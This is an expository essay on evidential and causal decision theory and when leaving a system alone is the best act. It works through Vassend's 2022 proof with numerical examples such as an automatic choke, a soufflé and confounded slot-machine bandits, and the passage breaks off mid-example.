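# Doing nothing as the best act: evidential decision theory, causal decision theory and null actions

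## Two rules for choosing, and what it means for an act to have no influence

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will follow from her choice. Most decision theorists agree that she should take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility, using probabilities conditional on performing that act. Causal decision theory (CDT) is a family of rules that rank acts by what the agent can expect them to cause, holding fixed whatever the acts cannot affect.

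The two theories usually give the same answer, and philosophers have mostly compared them on contrived puzzles where they don't. The dispute over doing nothing concerns a more ordinary kind of case. Suppose a computer works well on most days but sometimes freezes, there is no repair shop nearby, and its owner knows nothing about computers. She should probably leave it alone. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) argues that CDT can represent the reasoning behind this advice and EDT cannot. Part of that reasoning is that leaving the computer alone has no influence on how it runs. There are several possible definitions of "no influence", and they don't agree.

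### Acts, states and conditional probabilities

A decision problem, in the standard set-up, consists of the acts an agent can perform, the states of the world she is unsure about, and an outcome for every pairing of an act with a state. Her utilities are numbers for how much she wants each outcome. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has the example of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam, with these utilities:

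| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

In each column, not studying has the higher utility. So the student might reason that studying is a waste of an evening whether she is going to pass or fail. Her mistake is to forget that studying makes passing more likely. She should let the probabilities of the states vary with the act. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

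The 0.9 and the 0.2 are conditional probabilities. The probability of a state S given an act A is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of A:

P(S | A) = P(S & A) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero.

In effect, one throws out every possibility in which A is false and rescales what remains so that it adds up to 1. EDT uses these numbers as the weights in every decision:

**EDT:** EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(S, A)

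Here U(S, A) is the utility of doing A in state S, and the sum runs over all the states.

A conditional probability measures how strongly one thing is evidence for another, even when the first has no influence on the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is some reason to expect heads on the next, but the first toss doesn't influence the second.

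### Causal graphs and the do-operator

To keep evidence and influence apart, many causal decision theorists use causal graphs. A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* entry works through one with three nodes. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, which she cannot detect. The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana on her way to work, and it also tends to give her a migraine. Bananas do nothing to migraines. The graph is:

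banana ← deficiency → migraine

The deficiency is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlated even though neither influences the other. Cheryl has it on 20 days out of 100. On those days, she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and, independently, gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days, both probabilities are 0.1.

Out of 100 days, she eats a banana on 18 of the deficient days and 8 of the others, or 26 in total. She gets a migraine on about 17 of those 26 days, so P(migraine | banana) is roughly 0.65. She gets one on about 9 of the 74 days without a banana, so P(migraine | no banana) is roughly 0.12. Eating a banana is therefore evidence of a migraine.

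An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to a value by force and so cuts it off from its usual causes. On the graph, this means erasing every arrow that points into that variable. The arithmetic follows the same pattern. The graph allows one to write the probability of any combination of the three variables as a product with one factor per node:

P(deficiency) × P(banana | deficiency) × P(migraine | deficiency)

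To compute the effect of do(banana), strike out the middle factor, since the deficiency no longer has any say in whether Cheryl eats, and leave the other two as they were. The probability of a migraine is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Under do(no banana) it is also 0.26. The interventionist version of CDT uses these probabilities in place of the conditional ones:

**CDT:** EU(A) = Σ P(S | do(A)) × U(S, A)

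If a banana is worth 1 to Cheryl and a migraine costs her 20, the evidential formula gives about −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining, so she should abstain. The causal formula gives −4.2 and −5.2, so she should enjoy her banana. Most people find the second piece of advice more sensible. (Other versions of CDT, such as those of David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, reach it without the do-operator, by building the causal facts into the states.)

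The two formulas also require different data. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that one could in principle estimate the evidential quantity by watching similar agents face the same choice and recording how they fared. To estimate the causal quantity, one would want an experiment that randomly assigns acts to such agents.

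Defenders of EDT standardly answer cases like Cheryl's by holding the confounder fixed. Whether or not Cheryl eats, the probability of a migraine is 0.9 if she has the deficiency and 0.1 if she doesn't, so eating and migraines are no longer correlated once the deficiency is held fixed. Cheryl cannot observe her potassium level, but in many realistic cases the common cause works through a craving or other feeling that the agent notices. Once the agent takes that feeling into account, the act gives no further evidence about the cause. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Vassend calls EDT with this sort of correction "sophisticated" EDT, and he argues against both the sophisticated and the naive versions.

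In P(S | do(A)), the term do(A) marks a new probability distribution, which one gets by altering the old graph. It is not another event to condition on, despite its place to the right of the bar. "Intervention" is a technical term and doesn't simply mean a free or deliberate act. The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* gives the example of random electromagnetic fluctuations in someone's muscles that make her reach for one box instead of two. The fluctuations are interventions on her choice in the technical sense, since they break its link with her character, yet she does not control them. Conversely, an agent whose character fully determines what she does may face a real decision without being able to intervene in the technical sense.

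The most famous case in which the two rules recommend different acts is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both that box and a clear one holding £1,000. A reliable predictor has already put £1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, the evidential formula gives £950,000 for taking one box and £51,000 for taking two. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, note that the right answer remains controversial. This is a Newcomb problem because the worse act is correlated with a good state that it does nothing to promote. The frozen computer case lacks this feature, since nobody has predicted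 what the computer's owner will do, and no hidden factor both leads her to go to the cinema and keeps the machine running.

### The averaging identity

Before the student in the exam example decides, she may have an opinion about whether she will pass. That unconditional probability, P(E), is her forecast. She may also have an opinion about what she is going to do, and the probability she gives to her own performing of an act is her act credence. The probability calculus ties the two together:

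P(E) = P(E | A₁) × P(A₁) + P(E | A₂) × P(A₂) + …

with one term for every act open to her. So the forecast is the average of the probabilities conditional on each act, weighted by the act credences. Call this the averaging identity. If the student thinks it 60% likely that she will study, her forecast for passing must be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If she knows herself to be lazy and puts studying at 10%, it must be 0.27. It can never fall below 0.2 or rise above 0.9, and where it lies between them depends on what she expects of herself.

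Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent has no act credences, or degrees of belief about what she will do, while she is making up her mind. James Joyce replied that she may legitimately have them, though CDT can manage without them. The disagreement matters less here because an agent with no act credences must still have a forecast that some set of act credences could have produced. Vassend describes a student who is 20% confident of passing if she studies, 20% confident if she doesn't, and 90% confident of passing overall. We can tell that her beliefs are irrational without knowing how likely she thinks she is to study, because no answer would bring the average up to 90%.

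The identity holds within a single probability distribution and does not carry over to interventions. Each do(A) has its own distribution, so the forecast need not lie between P(E | do(A₁)) and P(E | do(A₂)). A system may therefore do better when left alone than under any setting someone forces on it.

### Three meanings of "no influence"

A cook with a soufflé in the oven can leave the oven alone, turn the heat down slightly, or open the door to look. The table gives the probability that the soufflé rises given each act, and her credence that she will perform each act on two evenings. There are no confounders, so the conditional probabilities are also the interventional ones.

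| Act | Probability of rising, given the act | Act credence, Monday | Act credence, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the oven alone | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Turn the heat down | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Open the door | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| *Forecast* | | *0.80* | *0.74* |

One natural test of whether leaving the oven alone influences whether the soufflé rises is to compare the probability of rising given the act with the forecast. The act has no influence when P(E | A) = P(E). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) entry, the central idea of probabilistic theories of causation is that causes change the probabilities of their effects, and it is easy to go from there to reading "no influence" as "no change in probability". By this test, leaving the oven alone has no influence on Monday, when both numbers are 0.8, but does have influence on Tuesday,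 when the probability given the act is 0.8 and the forecast is 0.74. Yet the oven and the batter are the same on both evenings, and only the cook's expectations about herself have changed.

A harmful act can also pass the test. Suppose that on Tuesday she might also slam the kitchen door, which would cut the soufflé's chances to 0.74. If she makes room for this option by lowering her credences in the other three acts proportionally, her forecast stays at 0.74. Slamming the door then counts as having no influence, because her forecast equals the soufflé's chances if she slams it.

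Alternatively, one can compare the probability of the outcome given the act with its probability when nobody interferes. By this standard, leaving the oven alone has no influence on either evening, whatever the cook thinks she will do, but slamming the door has some. This is probably what most people mean when they say that going to the cinema won't affect the computer. The standard requires a separate notion of what happens without interference, which the forecast alone does not provide.

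The strictest standard is that the outcome be equally probable under every act on the list. Tomorrow's weather meets it, and the soufflé doesn't, since its three probabilities are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4. The standard applies to a whole set of options, so it cannot single out one idle act among several that matter. People who advise leaving a computer alone must mean something else, because they believe that meddling would make things worse. Vassend explicitly sets this standard aside. It still has some merit, because an effect is a comparison. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Interventions versus Predicting Future Outcomes*, an article on statistical method, defines the effect of a treatment only relative to some other treatment. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, took causal claims to convey information about how the probability of an outcome varies across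 the alternatives. He was responding to a problem with lumping alternatives together. If "not doing A" covers several quite different things, the probability of the outcome given "not doing A" is a weighted average of its probabilities under each of them, so the comparison with A depends on how they are weighted.

The choice of comparison can greatly change an estimated effect. *The Role of the Natural Course in Causal Analysis* (Rudolph, Cartus and colleagues, 2021) shows this with data from a trial of low-dose aspirin in women trying to conceive. Among the women assigned to aspirin, 70.4% became pregnant within 26 weeks, although they had taken their pills as directed in only about three-quarters of the weeks. The researchers estimated that perfect compliance would have led to 5.0 more pregnancies per 100 women than actually occurred, and 25.9 more than if none of the women had ever complied.

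Epidemiologists call the 70.4% the natural course, meaning what happened with no intervention to change how the women took their pills. But the figure also depends on what the women themselves did, since some took the aspirin faithfully and others forgot. To a woman deciding whether to keep taking it, the figure looks more like a forecast that already includes the various things she might do.

An observer who isn't considering intervening in a system can use one probability both to forecast what will happen and to describe what would happen if the system were left undisturbed. An agent who might intervene cannot assume that these two probabilities are equal, and much of the dispute over doing nothing depends on which one she means when she says that leaving the system alone changes nothing. For evidential decision theory, Vassend takes her to mean that the probability of E given the act equals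 the forecast. For causal decision theory, he also writes the claim as an equality with P(E), but there P(E) describes the system apart from anything she might do to it.

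## A system best left alone, worked through with numbers

The owner of the unreliable computer has no figures for how likely any particular change is to help. Vassend thinks she can still decide correctly because she believes that leaving the machine alone won't affect how well it runs and that tinkering will probably make it run worse. To test whether the two decision theories can represent these beliefs, he replaces the computer with a system small enough to calculate with.

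The system has three variables, each with two possible values. U influences X, and both of them influence E:

U → X, U → E, X → E

The good outcome, E₁, occurs exactly when X matches U, that is, when X₁ occurs with U₁ or X₂ occurs with U₂. The agent can force X to X₁, force X to X₂, or leave the system alone and do something irrelevant, such as watching a film. She cannot see or change U. She cares only about getting E₁, so let E₁ have utility 1 and E₂ utility 0. The expected utility of an act is then the probability of E₁.

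Vassend leaves the variables abstract, but the automatic choke in an old car is roughly what he has in mind. A cold petrol engine needs a rich mixture of fuel and air to start, but a warm engine floods if it gets one. The choke adjusts the mixture (X) to the engine's temperature (U), and the car starts (E₁) if the two match. Suppose someone has borrowed the car, doesn't know when it last ran, and wonders whether to set the choke by hand.

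Vassend assumes only that U₁ and U₂ are about equally likely and that X usually matches U. He gives no exact numbers, so the ones here are purely illustrative. Suppose the engine is cold half the time, so P(U₁) = 0.5, and the choke sets the right mixture on 90% of occasions, whether the engine is cold or warm. If nobody touches the choke, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| | X₁ (rich mixture) | X₂ (lean mixture) |
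|---|---|---|
| U₁ (cold engine) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| U₂ (warm engine) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The car starts in the top left and bottom right cells, so leaving the choke alone gives E₁ a probability of 0.9.

Forcing the rich mixture erases the arrow from U to X. The engine is as likely to be cold as before, but the mixture is now rich in either case, and the car starts only if the engine is in fact cold:

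P(E₁ | do(X₁)) = P(E₁ | X₁, U₁) × P(U₁) + P(E₁ | X₁, U₂) × P(U₂) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

By the same reasoning, P(E₁ | do(X₂)) = P(U₂) = 0.5. Setting the choke by hand, in either direction, gives the engine a 0.5 chance of starting, down from 0.9.

So forcing X₁ succeeds with probability P(U₁), and forcing X₂ succeeds with probability P(U₂). Equations 15 and 16 in Vassend's article swap these probabilities, apparently because of a subscript error. The error doesn't undermine his argument, because he takes both probabilities to be moderate. But if one state were much more likely than the other, someone who relied on the printed equations would force the wrong value.

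### Why forcing X does worse

When nobody interferes with the choke, the car starts 90% of the time whether the mixture is rich or lean, so neither setting is bad in itself. The choke works well because its setting varies with the temperature, which the driver can't see. If she fixes the setting herself, it no longer depends on the temperature, and she has no other way to match the two.

Choosing at random which value to force won't help her either. If she tosses a coin, her chance of success is the average of her chances under the two forced values, and no other random method can do better than the larger of those chances. Information would help. A mechanic who can tell a cold engine from a warm one 95% of the time could set the choke by hand and start the car 95% of the time. Similarly, the computer's owner would be sensible to take her machine to a repair shop if there is one. The reason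 to leave a system alone depends on who is thinking of interfering and what she can find out.

The example depends on the arrow from U to X. Suppose the choke breaks and gives a rich mixture 60% of the time, whatever the temperature, and the engine is cold 70% of the time. If the driver leaves the choke alone, the car starts with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. If she forces the rich mixture, it starts with probability 0.7. Leaving the broken choke alone amounts to picking one of the forced settings at random, so the probability of starting is a weighted average of 0.7 and 0.3 and can't exceed 0.7. Leaving a working choke alone can do better than either forced setting because its probability of starting isn't an average of theirs.

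### When leaving the system alone is best

Call the probability that X matches U when nobody interferes the match rate, m. Leaving the system alone yields E₁ with probability m, forcing X₁ yields it with probability P(U₁), and forcing X₂ yields it with probability P(U₂). The null act is therefore the best of the three exactly when

m > P(U₁) and m > P(U₂).

The next table keeps the match rate at 0.9 and varies how often the engine is cold.

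| P(U₁) | Leave alone | Force X₁ | Force X₂ | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Leave alone |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Leave alone |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Tie between leaving alone and forcing X₁ |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Force X₁ |

In the last row, the choke is just as reliable as before, but the driver should override it. The choke sets the wrong mixture on one start in ten, whereas a driver who always forces the rich mixture is wrong on only one start in twenty. Leaving the choke alone does better than forcing the rich mixture when the engine is warm and the choke correctly sets a lean mixture, which has probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. It does worse when the engine is cold and the choke wrongly sets a lean mixture, which has probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The difference, 0.05, is the gap between 0.95 and 0.9 in the table.

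So a system must work well most of the time and also do better than the best fixed setting would. Vassend ensures this by assuming that the two states of U are about equally likely. An agent can then apply the condition without precise probabilities. If she is sure that neither state of U is more than 70% likely, and that X matches U more than 70% of the time, she can conclude that she should leave the system alone. This fits his claim that people often make such decisions without being able to calculate expected utilities.

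### Choosing where to intervene

Computer scientists came across the same structure while studying multi-armed bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", with unknown payouts, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. The agent has to balance trying new arms against sticking with the best so far. In *Structural Causal Bandits* (2018), Lee and Bareinboim studied bandits in which each arm is an intervention on some set of variables in a causal graph. One arm is the empty intervention, which leaves every variable alone.

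Lee and Bareinboim give an example almost identical to Vassend's. A hidden variable U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, Z always takes the opposite value to U, X copies Z, and the reward is 1 if X differs from U and 0 otherwise. If the agent does nothing, X always differs from U, so she always gets the reward. If she forces X to 0 or to 1, she gets it half the time. More generally, if U is 1 with probability α, the highest expected reward she can get by forcing X is the larger of α and 1 − α. This is the condition from the choke example, with a mechanism that never fails. Lee and Bareinboim add that a little random noise in each variable doesn't change the ranking, so the result doesn't depend on a perfect mechanism. Their paper came out four years before Vassend's, although he had submitted a first version of his in 2013.

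Intervening can also be the better choice with the same graph. Lee and Bareinboim change only the reward, to X + U. Doing nothing now always yields 1, since one of X and U is 1 and the other is 0, while forcing X to 1 yields 1.5 on average. An agent may therefore know which variables influence which and still not know whether to intervene.

She can at least narrow down the options, and Lee and Bareinboim prove that the following test finds every set of variables that could be the best one to set:

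1. Pick a set of variables and erase all the arrows into it, including those from hidden causes.
2. Start a group that contains only the outcome. Considering only variables that can still influence the outcome, add any that share a hidden cause with a member of the group, along with anything that the new members influence. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.
3. Find the variables outside the group that have arrows into it. The set from step 1 can be optimal if and only if it consists of exactly these variables.

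In Vassend's system, U is hidden and X is the only variable that the agent can set. For the empty set, there are no arrows to erase. The group begins with E, and X joins it because X and E share the hidden cause U. No variable outside the group now has an arrow into the group, so the result is the empty set again and doing nothing can be optimal. For the set that contains only X, erasing the arrows into X cuts its link to U, so the group never grows beyond E. Only X has an arrow into the group, so forcing X can also be optimal. Both results match the table, where doing nothing is best at P(U₁) = 0.5 and forcing X₁ is best at 0.95.

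Doing nothing passes the test only because of the hidden common cause. If no unobserved variable influences both the outcome and something upstream of it, Lee and Bareinboim show that the agent can always do at least as well by setting all the outcome's direct causes.

In an intermediate case in the simulations, Z influences X, X influences the reward, and a hidden variable influences both X and the reward. The best policy is to set Z and leave X to respond. An algorithm that always set both variables never tried this, and after 1,000 rounds its average cumulative regret (its total shortfall compared with the best arm) was about 272. An algorithm that chose only among the sets that pass the test had a regret of about 16, and by the last round it was choosing the best arm almost 99% of the time.

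### When the natural mechanism is the problem

Hidden causes can also make doing nothing the worst option. In 2015, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, described a greedy casino that has studied its customers. It knows that a gambler's choice between two slot machines depends on whether she is drunk and whether a machine is blinking, though gamblers are unaware of this. All four combinations are equally common. The casino sets the payouts so that the machine she is drawn to is always the worse one:

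| Gambler | Machine blinking? | Her natural choice | Chance of winning there | Chance on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | No | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Yes | Machine 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Drunk | No | Machine 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Drunk | Yes | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time. The law requires a payout rate of 30%, so state inspectors recruit players from the casino floor and pay them to play a machine chosen at random. These players win 30% of the time on each machine, so the casino passes the inspection.

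An experimenter who looked only at the inspectors' data would conclude that the choice of machine makes no difference. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that a gambler can do better by treating her own inclination as evidence about the hidden factors. When she feels drawn to machine 1, her chance of winning is 15% on machine 1 and 45% on machine 2. When she feels drawn to machine 2, the chances are reversed, so she should always go against her inclination. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, a standard learning algorithm that ignored the gambler's inclination had an average regret of about 150, as expected from winning 30% of the time instead of 45%. Bareinboim and colleagues' algorithm, which used the inclination, had a regret of about 1.

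An agent in Vassend's system can use the same trick if she can see which value X is about to take. She can let X take that value, always force X₁, always force X₂, or always reverse it. Reversing it succeeds with probability 1 − m, so it is a bad idea if the choke is right 90% of the time and a good one if the choke is right 10% of the time. The causal graph is the same in both cases. The owner is justified in leaving the computer alone because, in the owner's experience, it usually works. A gambler in the greedy casino has no such experience.

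Suppose, in a similar case from medicine, that researchers use a large, flawless randomised trial to find the best rule for treating patients based on their recorded characteristics. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, note that a doctor may outperform the rule because she notices things about a patient that the trial didn't record. Her usual choice of treatment corresponds to X, and what she notices corresponds to U. Replacing her judgement with the rule is like setting the choke by hand, except that the rule responds to the recorded characteristics.

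Laurendeau and colleagues propose policies that leave treatment to the doctor up to some point, which can differ from patient to patient, and then switch to an algorithm. These policies include switching at the very start and never switching, so the best of them can't do worse than either the doctor alone or the usual algorithm alone. Finding the best one is difficult because it requires data on what doctors would have done. Their running example is a trial with 630 back-pain patients, which did not record the doctors' own recommendations. They therefore consider how to combine the trial data with observational data on decisions doctors make at their own discretion.

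### Finding X at a value and forcing it there

In the choke example, forcing a rich mixture gives the driver only a 0.5 chance of starting the car, but the conditional probability of starting given a rich mixture is higher. In the first table, the mixture is rich with probability 0.5, and it is rich and the car starts with probability 0.45, so P(E₁ | X₁) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. If the driver took this as her chance of success when she forces the rich mixture, she would wrongly think that forcing it was as good as leaving the choke alone.

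The error gets worse if the engine is cold 70% of the time. The probability of a rich mixture and a cold engine is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the probability of a rich mixture and a warm engine is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so P(E₁ | X₁) = 0.63 / 0.66, or about 0.95. If the driver leaves the choke alone, her chance of starting the car is 0.9. A driver who compared these two numbers would set the mixture to rich, and her chance would fall to 0.7.

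Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call these two activities "seeing" and "doing". A rich mixture is good evidence that the engine is cold if the driver finds it that way and nobody has touched the choke, but it is no evidence about the engine if she has just made it rich herself.

An evidential decision theorist can respect this difference without using the do-operator, because the act she conditions on is forcing X to X₁. That X has the value X₁ is a different proposition, which can also be true when she has left the system alone. Vassend shows how to write this down with ordinary conditional probabilities. Add a variable A for the agent's act to the graph, with an arrow from A to X. If the agent leaves the system alone, X depends on U as it did before, and if she forces a value, X takes that value regardless of U. With the original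 numbers, the results are:

| Act | Probability of E₁ given the act (EDT) | Probability of E₁ under an intervention that sets the act (CDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Force X₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Force X₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave the system alone | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two columns are identical because U influences X but not the agent's choice of act. As in the computer case, there is no confounder for the tickle defence to correct.

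With these probabilities, EDT and CDT therefore both correctly recommend leaving the system alone, and Vassend doesn't claim otherwise. He questions how evidential decision theorists could arrive at the probabilities and what they can say about them. A driver who has only ever watched the choke work by itself has plenty of data on how often the car starts when the mixture is rich, but none on how often it starts when somebody has forced the mixture to be rich. She gets 0.5 by reasoning that setting the mixture by hand would break its link with temperature without making the engine any warmer or colder. This is causal reasoning, and Vassend argues that if evidential decision theorists may freely use it to justify their conditional probabilities, their theory differs little from CDT. He also thinks that a theory of rational choice should be able to represent the computer owner's reasons for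 going to the cinema, as well as the fact that she ought to go.

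## The proof that evidential theory cannot hold both claims

Most arguments for CDT over EDT describe a case in which EDT recommends a foolish act. The argument that Vassend published in the philosophy journal *Ergo* at the end of 2022 is different, since both theories recommend leaving the choke or the computer alone. He asks whether each theory can represent an inference that people make when they have no probabilities to calculate with. (His acknowledgements thank reviewers at many journals, "most of whom have disliked the paper".)

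The inference has two premises:

- **Claim 1:** Leaving the system alone will not influence the probability that it behaves well.
- **Claim 2:** Interfering with the system in any way will lower that probability.

If both claims are true, leaving the system alone is best. The computer's owner can draw this conclusion without knowing how often the machine freezes or how much damage she would do with a screwdriver. Vassend argues that an evidential decision theorist cannot consistently accept both claims. His proof is nearly right, but it fails for an agent who is certain that she won't interfere.

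### The claims in evidential form

For the three-variable system, Vassend restates the claims in terms of belief. Let A₁ be forcing X to X₁, A₂ forcing X to X₂, and A₃ the null act. Claim 1 is then that supposing A₃ doesn't change the agent's confidence in the good outcome, E₁. Claim 2 is that supposing A₁ or A₂ lowers that confidence.

An evidential decision theorist uses a single probability distribution and supposes an act by conditioning on it. So Vassend takes her to regard an act as affecting an outcome when the probability of the outcome given the act differs from its unconditional probability. This gives:

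**Claim 1 (EDT):** P(E₁ | A₃) = P(E₁)

**Claim 2 (EDT):** P(E₁ | A₁) < P(E₁) and P(E₁ | A₂) < P(E₁)

This is the comparison with the forecast, the test that the cook's oven passed on Monday and failed on Tuesday. Vassend says that EDT is a theory of rational choice and is compatible with any account of causal influence, so he doesn't attribute a theory of causation to evidentialists. He claims that this equation is the natural way for an evidentialist to take the idleness of the null act into account when deliberating, and he challenges evidentialists who don't like his translation to find a better one.

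Either claim can be true by itself. On Monday, Claim 1 was true of the cook and her oven but Claim 2 wasn't, because turning the heat down would have improved the soufflé's chances. The driver with the automatic choke can be in the opposite position. Her car starts with probability 0.9 if she leaves the choke alone and 0.5 if she sets it by hand. If she thinks it 80% likely that she will leave it alone, her forecast is

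0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

Setting the choke by hand would lower her confidence from 0.82 to 0.5, as Claim 2 requires. But leaving it alone would raise her confidence to 0.9, so Claim 1 is false.

Vassend concludes that evidentialists have two unattractive options. They can accept that going to the cinema changes how one should expect the computer to behave, or that interfering with the computer would make one expect it to do better. He slightly overstates the second option, because Claim 2 would also be false if some way of interfering made no difference. But that would still contradict the owner's belief that every way of interfering would make things worse.

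### What the proof assumes

Vassend's proof covers any number of acts, A₁ to Aₙ, where Aₙ is the null act, and any number of states. He assumes that the utility of a state doesn't depend on which act the agent performs in it, so he can write U(S) in place of U(S, A). This assumption holds for the driver because she cares only about whether the car starts.

He thinks the assumption is harmless in general, because one can always divide the states finely enough to include everything the agent cares about. But this finer division can make Claim 1 false. If the computer's owner enjoys films, the states must specify whether she sees one, and going to the cinema affects the probability of those states. So the proof applies most naturally to agents who care only about how the system behaves.

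Given this assumption, let V be the expected utility that the agent gets by using her forecast for each state:

V = Σ P(S) × U(S)

Let Vᵢ be the expected utility of the act Aᵢ, calculated with P(S | Aᵢ) instead of P(S). Claim 1 generalises to P(S | Aₙ) = P(S) for every state S, so Vₙ = V. Claim 2 becomes Vᵢ < V for every act other than the null act Aₙ.

Vassend calls V the "antecedent" expected utility and suggests that we may think of it as what the agent would expect from the system if she left it alone. For an evidentialist, this is a substantial assumption, because what she would expect in that case is Vₙ. Describing V this way therefore already grants Claim 1.

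The proof also needs the probabilities conditional on each act. The usual ratio formula divides by the probability of the act, and Vassend doesn't want his argument to depend on whether agents have credences in their own acts. So he treats conditional probabilities as primitive, meaning that the agent need not derive them from anything else.

He takes this idea from Hájek's *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003). Hájek argues that the ratio formula is problematic when the condition is a genuine possibility but its probability is zero, infinitesimal, vague or missing altogether. The driver can have no view on how likely she is to force the rich mixture and still be confident that the car has a 0.5 chance of starting if she does. Easwaran describes the disagreement similarly in *Conditional Probabilities*. On the primitive view, the ratio formula at best happens to give the right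 values and at worst sometimes gives the wrong ones.

If conditional probabilities are primitive, something must still connect them to the forecast. Vassend uses a principle that he calls Probabilistic Extendability. There must be at least one probability distribution Q over the acts such that, for every state S,

P(S) = P(S | A₁) × Q(A₁) + … + P(S | Aₙ) × Q(Aₙ).

This is the averaging identity with Q in place of the act credences. The proof requires only that Q exist, so the agent need not believe that Q describes her or have any beliefs about what she will do.

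Vassend defends the principle with the example of a student who is 20% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't, but 90% confident of passing overall. No Q exists for her, since any average of 20% and 20% is 20%.

Extendability allows the driver any forecast from 0.5 to 0.9, including both endpoints.

### The proof line by line

Suppose that both claims and Extendability are true, and let Q be a distribution of the kind that Extendability requires. The argument then runs as follows:

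1. By Claim 2, every interfering act has a lower expected utility than the forecast: Vᵢ < V for each i < n.
2. Multiply both sides by Q(Aᵢ): Vᵢ × Q(Aᵢ) < V × Q(Aᵢ).
3. Add up these inequalities for all the interfering acts. The total on the left is still less than the total on the right.
4. By Claim 1, Vₙ × Q(Aₙ) = V × Q(Aₙ). Add this to the two totals, which now cover all the acts: Σ Vᵢ × Q(Aᵢ) < Σ V × Q(Aᵢ).
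5. On the right, V is the same in every term and the values of Q add up to 1, so the total is V.
6. On the left, group the terms by state instead of by act. Each U(S) is now multiplied by Σ P(S | Aᵢ) × Q(Aᵢ), which by Extendability is P(S). So the total on the left is also V.
7. Therefore V < V, which is a contradiction.

Suppose the driver accepts both claims, so that her forecast is 0.9, and Q gives 0.1 to each of the two ways of forcing the choke and 0.8 to leaving it alone. For each way of forcing it, line 2 is 0.05 < 0.09. Line 3 adds these to give 0.10 < 0.18. Leaving the choke alone contributes 0.72 to each side, so line 4 is 0.82 < 0.90. The left side, 0.82, is the average of the conditional probabilities, which Extendability requires to equal her forecast of 0.90.

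Much the same argument fits into one sentence: an average cannot equal its strictly highest member if any lower member has positive weight. If the tallest player in a basketball team is taller than all her teammates, her height can't be the average height of the team. The forecast is an average of the probabilities conditional on the acts. Claim 1 sets the probability conditional on the null act equal to this average, and Claim 2 puts all the others below it. (CDT escapes because it doesn't treat the probability of the outcome under each act as part of such an average.)

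In his abstract, Vassend says the result shows that, on EDT, acts without influence on the desired outcome "are never optimal". This is too strong. If someone cares only about tomorrow's weather, none of her acts can influence it, so all of them are tied for best. The proof concerns only an idle act that is strictly better than every alternative.

### Why holding confounders fixed does not help

Holding the potassium deficiency fixed helped in Cheryl's case because it removed a misleading correlation between bananas and migraines. The driver's conditional probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 aren't misleading, because they are exactly what she would get by intervening. The problem is how they relate to her forecast.

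The proof also works with any background factor held fixed. Suppose the driver learns some fact C and conditions all her probabilities on it. Her new forecast, P(E₁ | C), is again an average of the probabilities of E₁ given C and each act. If both claims are true of these new probabilities, the same contradiction follows. Learning C may make one of the claims false. For example, if she learns that the engine is cold, forcing the rich mixture is certain to work, so she should no longer leave the choke alone.

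The proof doesn't cover one other way of correcting for a confounder, in which the agent doesn't know its value and averages over the possibilities. Imagine a car whose choke is right only 60% of the time, and a driver who can either leave it alone or force the rich mixture. The engine is cold on half of all days. Without knowing why, she tends to meddle when it would help, and forces the rich mixture on 60% of cold days and 40% of warm ones. Her forecast for starting the car is

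0.5 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.5 × (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6.

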